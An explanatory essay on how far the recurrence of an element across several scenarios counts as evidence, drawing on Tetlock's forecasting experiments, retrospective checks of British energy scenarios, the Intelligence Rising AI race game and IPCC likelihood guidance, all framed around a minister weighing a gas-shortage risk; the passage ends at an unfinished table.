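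Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib's (2006) summary of the chapter. Tetlock had split the break-up of Canada into specific stories. In one, Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta moves closer to the United States. The experts gave each story a few per cent because it seemed likely enough, but they didn't lower the probabilities of the other outcomes enough to compensate.

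In a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. The effect was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It was also greater for experts than for well-informed amateurs, so the minister can't assume her gas specialists are immune.

Tetlock classed his experts as "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one favourite theory, or "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty better. Foxes usually made more accurate forecasts, but the scenarios affected them more, especially when they were working on their own specialism. Their open-mindedness, which usually helps them, seems to have hurt them here. A hedgehog who is sure that Canada will survive dismisses the story about Alberta, while a fox thinks it through and decides that it could happen.

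When Tetlock showed hedgehogs and foxes that their probabilities were impossible, the hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers. The foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, so the scenarios continued to influence their forecasts even after the totals were right.

Accuracy also fell, because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the impossible totals. The exercises covered only two countries, and LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. If Canada had broken up, the experts would have seemed right to take the idea seriously, whereas probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens.

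### When scenarios reduce confidence

Other research is more favorable to scenario planning. Schoemaker (1993) found that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency for people's choices to depend on how the options are worded. In field experiments on long-range investments, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found no overall change in experts' confidence, but the experts came to prefer more flexible options.

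Schoemaker's result is easier to reconcile with Tetlock's than it may appear. Suppose an official expects gas demand in 2040 to be between 90 and 110 units. She reads one scenario in which demand is 70 and another in which it is 130, and widens her range to between 75 and 125. She is less sure of the middle because both extremes now seem more believable to her. Tetlock's experts also found unusual outcomes more believable, but they had to give each one a probability, which exposed the error.

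However, scenarios can only broaden a reader's expectations about the things they vary. If demand is low in one scenario and high in another, they shift her estimate of demand in opposite directions, but if all five include a shortage, each one makes a shortage seem more likely to her. A set of scenarios can therefore make her properly uncertain about demand, trade and reactors but too confident that there will be a shortage.

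Considering the opposite outcome can reduce the bias that comes from explaining only one. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which Anderson showed people data on firefighters' attitudes to risk and their success at work. Some then explained why risk-takers would do better, and others why they would do worse. They kept believing in the relationship they had explained even after Anderson told them that the data were invented. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, greatly reduced this bias but did not remove it. Considering both possibilities before seeing any data worked equally well.

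Litchfield and Fan's two experiments used a case of employees stealing food at a chain of burger restaurants. Participants who wrote several explanations were more willing to delay action and look for more information, which is what scenario planners hope for. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they needed no more data. The minister's team might feel the same after reading five good explanations of a gas shortage, even though no one has checked any of them.

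### Three safeguards

Before she reads the scenarios, the minister should write down her estimate, her reasons and the exact definition of a shortage. Suppose she writes 20%. If her estimate rises after she has read them, she should name the facts that raised it. In the earlier calculation, one informative source justified an increase to 27%, and two independent ones an increase to 36%. If she now feels that 60% is right, she should be able to name what else she learned. Her first estimate may also have been too low because she missed a cause, like a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland, but then she can name that cause. If she can name neither, she has responded to the stories. The scenario writers should also record their estimates before they start writing.

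She should also have someone estimate the chance that there will be no shortage. Asking the same person both questions achieves little, because anyone who has just answered 40% will subtract and say 60%. She could instead ask half of her officials how likely a shortage is, and the other half how likely it is that power stations will get all the gas they need until the end of 2040. If the averages are 40% and 75%, they total 115%, so at least one group is wrong. Each official should also list reasons why the answer might be no. In a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, listing reasons against an answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but listing reasons for it did not.

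Finally, she should check that the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up to 100%. If she groups the futures by the main cause of their first shortage, her estimates might look like this.

| Outcome by the end of 2040 | Before reading | After reading | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage from a trade conflict | – | 15% | 12% |
| Shortage from late reactors | – | 10% | 8% |
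| Shortage from rapid electrification | – | 10% | 8% |
| Shortage from a weak economy | – | 10% | 8% |
| Shortage from closed import terminals | – | 5% | 4% |
| **Any shortage** | **20%** | **50%** | **40%** |
| No shortage | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

Dividing everything by 1.25 corrects the total, but it leaves the chance of a shortage at 40%, twice her original estimate. Tetlock's foxes were likewise still influenced by their scenarios. The result also depends on how she divided the outcomes. If she splits "no shortage" into new storage, lower demand, extra terminals and a pipeline that keeps working, her estimates for those four might add up to 110%. The total would then be 160%, and scaling would put the chance of a shortage at 31%.

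Neither 40% nor 31% is a better estimate just because the column adds up. She should go back to her original 20% and ask whether the scenarios contain any fact she hadn't already considered. If the only new fact is that the foreign supplier has recently broken two contracts, she should raise the chance of a shortage from a trade conflict, lower the chance of no shortage by the same amount, and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

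## Comparing recurring elements with what later happened

The minister won't know until the end of 2040 whether her scenarios were right about gas. But people have been writing scenarios for decades, and many of the dates in them have passed, so she can check whether the elements that old scenarios shared came true more often than the rest.

### A direct test

To test whether recurring elements are more likely to come true, a researcher would collect scenarios about one subject from several teams, all published before anyone knew the outcome. She would list their elements and count how many scenarios include, contradict or omit each one. Once the scenarios' dates had passed, judges who hadn't seen these counts would decide which elements had come true. If recurring elements are more likely to come true, those found in many scenarios should have done so more often than those found in only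 one.

The elements found in only one scenario are the control group. If 60% of the shared elements came true, that means little until we know whether the rate for the control group was 20% or 80%.

The elements in both groups also need to be equally specific, because vague elements recur and come true more often. Suppose the researcher has 40 elements in each group and gets these results.

| Elements that came true | Shared by many scenarios | Found in one scenario |
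|---|---|---|
| Vaguely worded | 21 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Precisely worded | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| All | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Vague elements came true 70% of the time and precise ones 30% of the time, whether or not scenarios shared them. The shared elements came true much more often overall only because they were more often vague.

Other elements recur because everyone already expects them. All scenarios for 2040 may assume that the country will still have a national grid, and it probably will. To allow for this, forecasters who haven't read the scenarios could estimate the probability of each element in advance. Recurrence adds information only if, among elements given similar probabilities, such as about 30%, the recurring ones come true more often than the others.

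The test needs many elements. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, a researcher would need nearly 100 elements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. She would need more if the elements were connected, since one recession can make dozens of them fail together.

A forecast of trouble can also fail because people acted to prevent the trouble, as Craig, Gadgil and Koomey point out in *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002). If the scenarios persuade the minister to build storage and no shortage follows, the judges would mark the shortage as a failed element. They should therefore record separately whether anyone tried to prevent the shortage.

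### Old energy forecasts and scenarios

Energy researchers have checked some of the elements that old forecasts and scenarios shared against what later happened. Craig and colleagues looked at forecasts from the 1970s of US energy use in 2000, dozens of which the US Department of Energy had summarised. Actual use was 105 exajoules, at the bottom of the range, so nearly all the forecasts were too high. The forecasters had not expected the economy to respond to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently. One exception, which the department's summary left out, was a scenario by Amory Lovins.

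Most of these were forecasts rather than scenarios, but they too could agree because they shared assumptions. Craig and colleagues note that long-range models generally assume the economy's underlying relationships change only gradually. Some forecasters also had a reason to predict growth. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission extended past growth in electricity use far into the future to make the case for nuclear power stations. After the oil shocks, growth fell to a few per cent a year, and by the 1980s orders for new nuclear plants had stopped.

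In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues compared twelve British energy scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 with later events. All twelve assumed steady economic growth, though at different rates, and none allowed for a recession like that of 2008, which cut energy demand. The exercises from the 1970s and 1980s all assumed that fossil fuels would stay expensive, but prices went down as well as up. They also expected coal to become more important, since people at the time thought gas too valuable to burn in power stations, but British electricity companies rapidly turned to gas in the 1990s "dash for gas". None of these earlier exercises considered that the government might privatise the electricity and gas industries and open them to competition, as it did in the 1980s and 1990s.

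Only one scenario of its time anticipated the role of gas. In 1982 researchers at the University of Birmingham used a computer model to find the cheapest energy supply with and without nuclear power, and the version without it drew attention to gas. Britain kept its nuclear power stations, but gas still became important, mainly because coal polluted the air.

An element shared by many scenarios can also come true for reasons other than those the scenarios gave. Most of the exercises after 1997 included cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions to limit climate change, and Britain's emissions from energy did fall between 1990 and 2010. But Trutnevyte and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the recession, the decline of heavy industry and the move away from coal to reduce local air pollution. Judges who checked only whether emissions fell would count this as a success, even though the scenarios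 largely missed the cause.

Many energy models also share the method of calculating the cheapest system that meets demand. In a separate paper, Trutnevyte (2016) found that Britain's electricity system did not develop in this way between 1990 and 2014. Its total cost differed from that of the cheapest system by 9% to 23%, depending on the assumptions. If an element appears in every scenario because the models always choose the cheapest option, its recurrence is therefore a poor guide to what companies and governments will do.

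### Eighty scenarios for 2022

In *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (2025), Gharde, Larkin and colleagues compared the UK's energy system in 2022 with more than 80 British scenarios from 2002 to 2009 and with those of their own institution, the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research.

Every scenario included coal in 2022, with or without carbon capture. British power stations still don't capture their carbon, and the last coal-fired station closed in 2024. The shared element was correct if it is worded as "Britain still burns some coal in 2022". But the Tyndall Centre's own scenarios described something closer to "coal is a major source of energy in 2022", which was false.

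Energy demand fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Many scenarios had demand falling, but only one, the Tyndall Centre's "Red", came close to the 2022 figure. Gharde and colleagues give several reasons for the fall, including greater efficiency, slower economic growth than the scenarios assumed, the movement of some manufacturing abroad and the Covid-19 pandemic.

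Most of the 2022 values in the comparison are estimates, since many scenarios described only 2050. Each estimate comes from a straight line drawn between the scenario's starting year and its end. A scenario starting at 147 million tonnes in 2002 would pass through 116 million in 2022 only if demand halved by 2050. A scenario in which demand fell quickly and then levelled off could have matched the real 2022 figure and still appear in the comparison as too high. The finding that only one scenario was close is therefore less certain than it sounds, though the straight-line method probably doesn't explain why so many were far too high.

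The errors went in different directions. The scenarios had transport using more electricity by 2022 than it did, and most also included hydrogen and biofuels. In reality, electricity supplied 2% of the energy for transport in Britain and oil 92%. All of the Tyndall Centre's scenarios had electricity supplying at least 55% of the energy used in homes by 2022. The actual share was 24%, barely higher than in 2002. That element recurred because one team made the same wrong judgment in each of its scenarios.

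These records show that an element can recur in nearly every scenario and still turn out wrong, but not how often this happens. Researchers looking back tend to pick out striking mistakes and have less reason to list the shared assumptions that held, such as that Britain would still have a national grid. They also notice the lone scenarios that did well, like those from Lovins, Birmingham and the Tyndall Centre. If 80 scenarios each contained five unique elements, and 20 of these 400 came true, a reader might hear about only the three most impressive and not learn that the success rate was 5%.

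Choosing a scenario because it was unusual would usually have led to a worse estimate than choosing one near the middle, and nobody could have known in 2005 that Red was the one to choose. Red is therefore not good evidence that unusual scenarios are better guides than common ones.

### Why the scenarios shared mistakes

In February 2026 the Tyndall Centre's researchers asked ten experts to explain why events had differed from the scenarios. Gharde, Mander and colleagues (2026) report the discussion in a second publication, *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*. One energy modeller recalled that government departments had commissioned many of the early studies and brought "a specific frame" to them. Several participants from other fields also thought such arrangements had limited what the scenarios explored.

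Gharde and colleagues find it striking that people from such different fields raised this point independently. But the workshop opened with a presentation of the earlier findings, and participants then wrote on shared online boards, so their answers may not have been independent.

The experts disagreed about carbon capture. One argued that its main function had been to delay regulation, and pointed out that in 2024 the world captured and stored only 0.03% of its carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Another thought it had been reasonable to expect the technology to succeed, because oil companies had used it for years and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". A specialist in the technology replied that the term covers many very different things. "Carbon capture" may therefore mean different technologies in different scenarios.

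Scenario writers favoured technologies that suited the existing economy, such as coal with carbon capture, and underestimated renewables and reductions in demand. Gharde and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone can't explain these errors, because it would have made the writers too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others with no overall pattern. The pattern is good evidence of a shared cause, but that cause needn't be the influence of governments or fossil-fuel companies. Writers who relied on the same evidence about costs in 2005 would have made the same mistakes.

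Trutnevyte and colleagues found more generally that the older scenarios mostly varied whatever people were worried about when they were written. Scenarios written after the oil crises of the 1970s concentrated on fuel prices and growth. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several included futures without nuclear power. The minister's five scenarios all date from 2023 to 2025, so she could check whether scenarios from ten or twenty years earlier also include a gas shortage. If only recent ones do, she should ask whether analysts have learned something new about the gas supply or are mostly responding to the news.

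The modeller who defended the old expectations about carbon capture was "absolutely certain" that the same thing was happening now with carbon removal, and called some current results fantastical. This is one expert's opinion, but the history of carbon capture is a good reason not to treat the amount of removal in many scenarios as evidence that anyone will build it.

### Emissions near the middle of the range

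Global emissions scenarios seem to have a better record. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2020) report in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* that carbon dioxide emissions have stayed near the middle of the projected ranges for three decades.

The sets of scenarios were wide enough to include the actual emissions path, but this doesn't show that their recurring elements were reliable. Some scenarios were far above that path and others far below it, so "emissions near the middle" was never an element they shared. By contrast, the British government's energy projections of 1995 and 2000 were too narrow. They varied only economic growth and fuel prices, and actual energy demand ended up outside their range.

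Global emissions can also stay near the middle of the scenario range more easily than it might seem, because they change fairly slowly and researchers have replaced the scenarios several times, starting each new set from recent emissions. A set published ten years ago has had little time to diverge from actual emissions.

To test whether the recurring assumptions were accurate, someone would have to identify those that nearly all the emissions scenarios shared, such as moderate growth in population and income, and compare each with what happened. Comparing only total emissions could miss errors that cancel out, for example if incomes grew faster than expected but energy use per dollar also fell faster.

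### Intelligence Rising

AI scenarios mostly concern future years, but people can begin to compare events with the elements that recurred in Intelligence Rising, a long-running role-playing game about a race to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what recurred in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

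The players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team can take two actions of almost any kind, such as signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and it decides what AI research to do. It may keep its choices secret. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and a facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Research advances through fixed levels. The highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

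Each game is in effect a scenario that a group writes by acting it out. A set of games has an advantage over a set of scenarios written by the same people, because different people make the decisions in each game, and they try to achieve their team's goals rather than tell a believable story. If many groups respond to the same situation in the same way, the situation may be the cause.

The evidence about what recurred is less systematic than the number of games suggests. The three facilitators who ran all 43 games had also designed the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth researcher who organised their recollections. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 games. The forms had questions on eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers, so the facilitators were already looking for some of the patterns they later reported. Each facilitator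 separately listed recurring storylines, using the forms and memory, and they then met and grouped the lists into twelve clusters. They described how often most clusters occurred with phrases such as "in quite a few games" rather than counts.

### Where the storylines came from

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game rule or mechanism connected with most of the clusters, which makes a rough sorting possible.

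| Likely main source | Recurring storylines | How the source could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Players gather researchers, data and chips; elections disrupt US plans; governments react slowly; blocs form along national lines | Research capacity speeds up progress; elections come every two turns; companies get ahead unless governments act early; each company has its home government in the game |
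| Facilitators' rulings | Several teams reach the top level together; cooperation usually needs government intervention and often breaks down; supply disruptions slow AI but don't stop it | A facilitator can announce a breakthrough to everyone, invite teams to break a treaty in secret, and decide how much damage a blockade does |
| Players' shared background | Conflict over Taiwan; disputes between the US government and companies over autonomous weapons | Players who follow AI policy already know these issues |
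| Real incentives | Espionage and cyberattacks; companies race and neglect safety; a team that is losing attacks the leader | Governments and companies outside the game also gain from secrets and from being first |

Most storylines have more than one source. Espionage is attractive to real governments, but the game also encourages it by giving each team a "cyber power" score and letting teams act in secret. The slow reaction of governments is closer to being fixed by the design, because the designers deliberately made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players could have acted early but usually didn't, so the storyline partly reflects their choices, though much of it was built into the game.

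The players' background may also explain why China usually acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the risks from AI. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders. Their actions as Chinese leaders are evidence about how they imagine China.

Changing the rules would separate these sources better than sorting the storylines afterwards. The designers could remove the secret actions from half of the games and see whether espionage became rare, or let companies choose which government to work with and see whether the blocs changed. They already have the material for one such comparison, because in 2023 they introduced a "policy tree" based on research on governing advanced AI and excluded the games that used it from the paper. If governments were just as slow and unimaginative in those games, a lack of ready-made policies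 was probably not the reason.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They say the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, knowingly and unknowingly, and that their recollections weren't independent because they regularly exchanged experiences. The three were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and the players tended to be young, educated and affluent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run their own games so people can compare the results. That would be much more informative than another 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

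### Comparing the game with events

The pace of AI progress built into the game can already be compared with what happened. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to show players that progress might surprise them. By 2024 they thought this pace had been more accurate than their own estimates. Rapid progress did occur, but its recurrence in every game wasn't evidence that it would, because the designers had built it in during 2019 and 2020.

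The choice of companies matched later events less well. Every game gave the leading roles to large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups were producing the most innovative systems. Both elements appeared in all 43 games, so counting games would not have helped a reader tell which one to trust.

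The storylines that came from the players are harder to check. One of the most common events was the theft of a company's secret methods or of its model weights, the numbers a developer needs to run a trained AI system. The facilitator knows about every theft in the game, but a real thief tries to leave no trace, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it. A confirmed case would therefore support the storyline, while a lack of confirmed cases would hardly count against it. What counts as a match also depends on how the storyline is worded, since an employee taking a few documents to a rival is much more ordinary than a government stealing a complete model.

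Another pattern seems to conflict with what later happened. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about the risks. If 40 games offered this choice and were independent trials, the chance of a delay in each was probably below about 7%, since a higher chance would have produced at least one delay more than 95% of the time.

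In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model release after internal safety tests. This is a counterexample if the recurring element is "AI companies never hold back a system for safety reasons". But the players were deciding about systems far more advanced than any that exist, which they believed could give their side lasting control of the future. They also often decided in the last turn, when waiting might lose them the game with no chance to recover, whereas a company that postpones a release can try again a few months later.

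The report about OpenAI is therefore suggestive and doesn't refute the pattern in the game, but it shows that the 7% figure can't apply to AI companies' decisions in general. The 40 refusals came from one set of rules with one kind of ending, and a different ending might have produced different decisions. Even within the game, players sometimes paused development before anyone reached the top level, which often led to better outcomes. Designers could test the effect of the ending by letting the game continue for an unknown number of turns after the first team is ready to deploy.

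### Grading AI 2027

In 2026 the AI 2027 team graded its own scenario against events, which few scenario writers do. Even a perfect grade would be little evidence about whether recurring elements come true more often than others, because identifying recurring elements requires more than one scenario.

Many of the scenario's claims also depend on how fast AI systems improve. If progress is slower than the team assumed, twenty late events might reflect a single mistake about speed. The grade covers only the early part of the story, which people could forecast largely by extending recent trends. Success there is limited evidence about the automation of AI research and the conflict between governments, which come later.

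The grade would be more useful as part of a larger comparison. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations have also published AI scenarios that cover the years up to about 2030. A researcher could now list the dated claims from these two projects and AI 2027, and mark which ones are shared. Forecasters who hadn't read the scenarios could then give each claim a probability. Because the Centre exchanged views with the AI 2027 team, the researcher should score claims that only those two projects share separately from claims that also appear in GO-Science's scenarios. Three projects are too few to establish how much confidence recurrence justifies in general, but listing the claims before the outcomes are known would prevent anyone from choosing claims to fit the outcomes.

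## Stating the result and using it in decisions

The minister has to brief the cabinet long before anyone can check her scenarios against events. If she says "all five scenarios include a gas shortage", her colleagues will probably take it as a forecast, although it only describes what is in five documents. She can prevent this by immediately explaining why the shortage recurs.

### Four ways to report a recurring element

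| Why the shortage recurs | What she could tell the cabinet |
|---|---|
| The design put it there | "All five scenarios include a gas shortage because we asked for scenarios of supply crises. Its recurrence is not evidence that one is coming." |
| The teams shared a source | "All five scenarios include a shortage, but four rely on the grid operator's forecast of gas imports. We count those four as one judgment." |
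| The teams used separate sources, but nobody has found a common cause | "Five teams with different data, none of which had seen the others' drafts, all included a shortage. We now think one is more likely, but we know of no cause that would produce it in other futures." |
| The teams used separate sources, and other evidence supports a common cause | "Production records show that our gas field will be nearly empty by 2040. If we then lose the pipeline, and have neither built storage nor cut demand, power stations will run short. Five separate teams reached the same conclusion." |

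Where she says "more likely", she should give her estimates before and after, since the phrase could describe a rise from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The statement about the gas field is the only one she could still support without the scenarios, so it starts with the production records and mentions the teams last. It is also conditional on losing the pipeline, so she has to estimate separately how likely that loss is.

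She needs two of these statements to report her results. The teams agree on a shortage mostly because they share a source, while the narrower claim that the country will lose its spare supply has a well-supported cause. If she merged the two into "the scenarios and the production records point to a shortage", the evidence about the field would seem to support more than it does.

### Confidence and likelihood

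The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) addresses the same difficulty with wording by giving IPCC authors two scales. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Likelihood is a range of probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

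Agreement can raise confidence without making an outcome probable. Suppose engineers have records of thousands of winter days and all agree that an import terminal fails on about one day in 1,000. Because the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they can have very high confidence in that rate, even though a failure tomorrow is exceptionally unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". The IPCC later gave a similar warning against inferring probabilities from the number of scenarios in its database.

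The minister would probably rate her five scenarios as "limited evidence, high agreement". The guidance allows authors to report just those words when they can't justify a confidence level. It also tells them not to write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because the phrase stands for a probability between 33% and 66%. If one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. For example, the minister can be nearly certain that losing the pipeline would cause a shortage if the country had no storage, but very unsure whether the country will lose the pipeline.

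The confidence scale has several weaknesses. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that authors may assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, so two chapters could label equally good findings differently. The scale may also count agreement twice, since the rating for evidence already includes consistency. This matters most when the sources overlap. The guidance describes evidence as most robust when it comes from several independent lines, but it doesn't rate independence separately, and an author who skips the audit can easily count four copies of the same evidence as four independent lines.

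A confidence level that isn't a probability is also hard to use in a decision. If officials report "medium confidence that a shortage will occur", the minister can't compare the cost of storage with the expected loss, and nobody can later check whether the officials were well calibrated. Some readers will supply a number anyway, which is somewhat understandable because confidence was a quantitative measure in the IPCC's previous report, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017).

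Still, the scale records how much new evidence could change an estimate, which a probability leaves out. An official might estimate a 25% chance of an import shortfall next winter from 40 years of records, and a 25% chance of a trade conflict from a guess. One new fact could easily move the guess to 10% or 50%, but would hardly change the estimate based on records. It would be best to give the minister both the probability and the confidence, as in "25%, with low confidence". The IPCC's guidance discourages this combination because it generally reserves likelihoods for findings with high confidence.

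### Deciding without a probability

Sometimes the minister can act without estimating the chance of a shortage, because one choice is acceptable whether or not one comes. Analysts compare choices by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. If she builds storage for 30 million and no shortage comes, her regret is 30 million. If she doesn't build it and a shortage costs the country 2 billion, her regret is 1.97 billion. One credible scenario with a shortage is enough for this comparison, so the other four add nothing.

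This works less well when many precautions compete for money. If officials bring her 50 measures against 50 different disasters, at 30 million each, the total is 1.5 billion, and she has to ask which disasters are more likely. She also needs to know how likely a gas shortage is when considering any measure that would do serious harm if gas stayed plentiful.

Lempert and colleagues recommend robust decision making, a method for finding robust strategies, for climate policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of everyone involved in the decision. It need not be the best strategy in any of them. They tried the method on global sustainable development and rejected several strategies before finding a promising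 one, which sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts policy every year, within limits on cost. They then asked RAND experts, standing in for the interested parties, to imagine surprises, and tested the strategy against those too.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a case at a water agency in Southern California. The analysts began by running the agency's 2005 plan, which relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change, through 200 simulated futures. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, and it failed in about 120 of the futures.

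Next they looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three together caused the high costs: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

The analysts then revised the plan. They kept the immediate investments the same but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act when the gap grew too large. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more surplus water for dry years. That version failed in 25 futures.

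The failures show which conditions would defeat the plan, and the agency could act on that information. But the share of failures is not a probability here, just as it would not be in a set of scenarios.

The minister can do the same on a small scale with her earlier figures for a cold day in 2040. The country may lose the pipeline, and a terminal that supplies 15 units may close, which gives four supply conditions. Demand could be 75, 90 or 100 units, so there are 12 futures.

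| Supply in 2040 | Gas available | Demand that causes a shortage | Gas available with storage | Demand that causes a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 110 | None | 135 | None |
| One terminal closes | 95 | 100 | 120 | None |
| The pipeline is lost | 80 | 90 or 100 | 105 | None |
| Both happen | 65 | 75, 90 or 100 | 90 | 100 |

Without storage, the country runs short in six of the 12 futures. With storage that can release 25 units, it runs short only in the one where the pipeline is lost, the terminal closes and demand is high. The minister could therefore build the storage now and decide in advance to buy more if the terminal's owner announces its closure.

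Running more futures can't reveal a possibility that the model leaves out, such as a failure of the storage itself. But varying an assumption that others have fixed can change the conclusion. In 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two US government bodies assumed that the government would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied the compensation from 0% to 100% of losses and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. The method's developers wrote this account, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how often it succeeds.

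### Common threads and low-regret moves

Advice based on scenarios can confuse a plan that works in every scenario with an event that happens in every scenario. *Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy BCG, presents four scenarios for 2050 and five "low-regret moves" for business leaders. In its online summary, BCG suggests that "common threads and trends across the four scenarios" can provide such moves.

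A response to an element that recurs in every scenario is not necessarily low-regret. All five gas scenarios include a shortage, so the minister might sign a 20-year contract with the main foreign supplier. The contract would help if reactors were late or electrification were rapid, but it would fail in the trade conflict, when that supplier cuts deliveries. By contrast, a cheap right to resell surplus gas could be useful whether gas was scarce or plentiful, so the case for it doesn't depend on a shortage recurring across the scenarios.

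Low-carbon sources supply between 55% and 90% of electricity in BCG's scenarios, according to a press release from BCG (2026), so all the scenarios share the result that most electricity is low-carbon. But a manufacturer that built enough factories for 90% could still lose heavily at 55%. In the same release, Lang recommends decisions that "hold up across very different conditions". That is the right test, but a company has to apply it to each move in each scenario, since what the scenarios share can only suggest which moves to test.

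A move that passes in all four scenarios may still fail in a fifth. The BCG Henderson Institute introduces the four as plausible and representative, then advises leaders to concentrate on "what's probable" and treat shocks as outliers. But the plausibility of these four scenarios doesn't make every other future improbable. Lang and colleagues do include a chapter on how shocks might affect the future, and a cautious company would also test its moves against those shocks.

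### Turning the shortage into questions that can be scored

If the minister does need a probability, she can improve it over time with short-range forecasts. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock propose attaching a cluster of such forecasts to each scenario. They think scenarios are too broad to guide a decision and single forecasts too narrow. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so they can't forecast 2050 directly. But they can forecast nearer events that would suggest which scenario is emerging.

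Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will gas run short?" fails the test, but it would pass if reworded as "Before the end of 2040, will the grid operator record a day on which power stations received less gas than they had ordered?"

Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of a scenario in which China dominates the world in 2050. They suggest asking whether China will control a particular island held by Taiwan by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television will overtake Voice of America in Africa. A change in one forecast shouldn't be decisive, but if all of them move in the same direction, the government may want to reconsider its strategy. The questions should also be varied, so that one misleading sign doesn't outweigh the rest.

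The proposal still requires judgment. Forecasters can score their answers about the island, but someone has to decide how useful control of the island is as evidence about 2050, and nobody can score that decision for decades. Some questions also provide little evidence because nearly everyone can predict the answer. China's economy had not grown by more than 10% in any year since 2010, so a "no" for 2023 would hardly have changed anyone's view.

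The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for finding more useful questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which nearer-term events would change each person's estimate and by how much, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. A question's value is the average size of the change its answer would cause in the extinction estimate, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. A shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore has little value as an indicator.

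Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But even the best question in the comparison, about AI causing deaths on a large scale, would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Such deaths would also be so close to the final outcome that the warning might come late. The sample was small, and the forecasters often spent under a minute on a question. The results also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and it will take until at least 2030 to see whether they do.

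More recently, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) combined the two ideas. Its method breaks scenarios into driving forces and observable signals, turns the most informative signals into forecasting questions, and uses the answers to revise the scenarios.

Suppose the minister now puts the probability of a gas shortage at 30%, between her earlier figures for one and two informative sources. The numbers here are invented. Her officials write three questions.

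| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of a shortage if "yes" | Chance of a shortage if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
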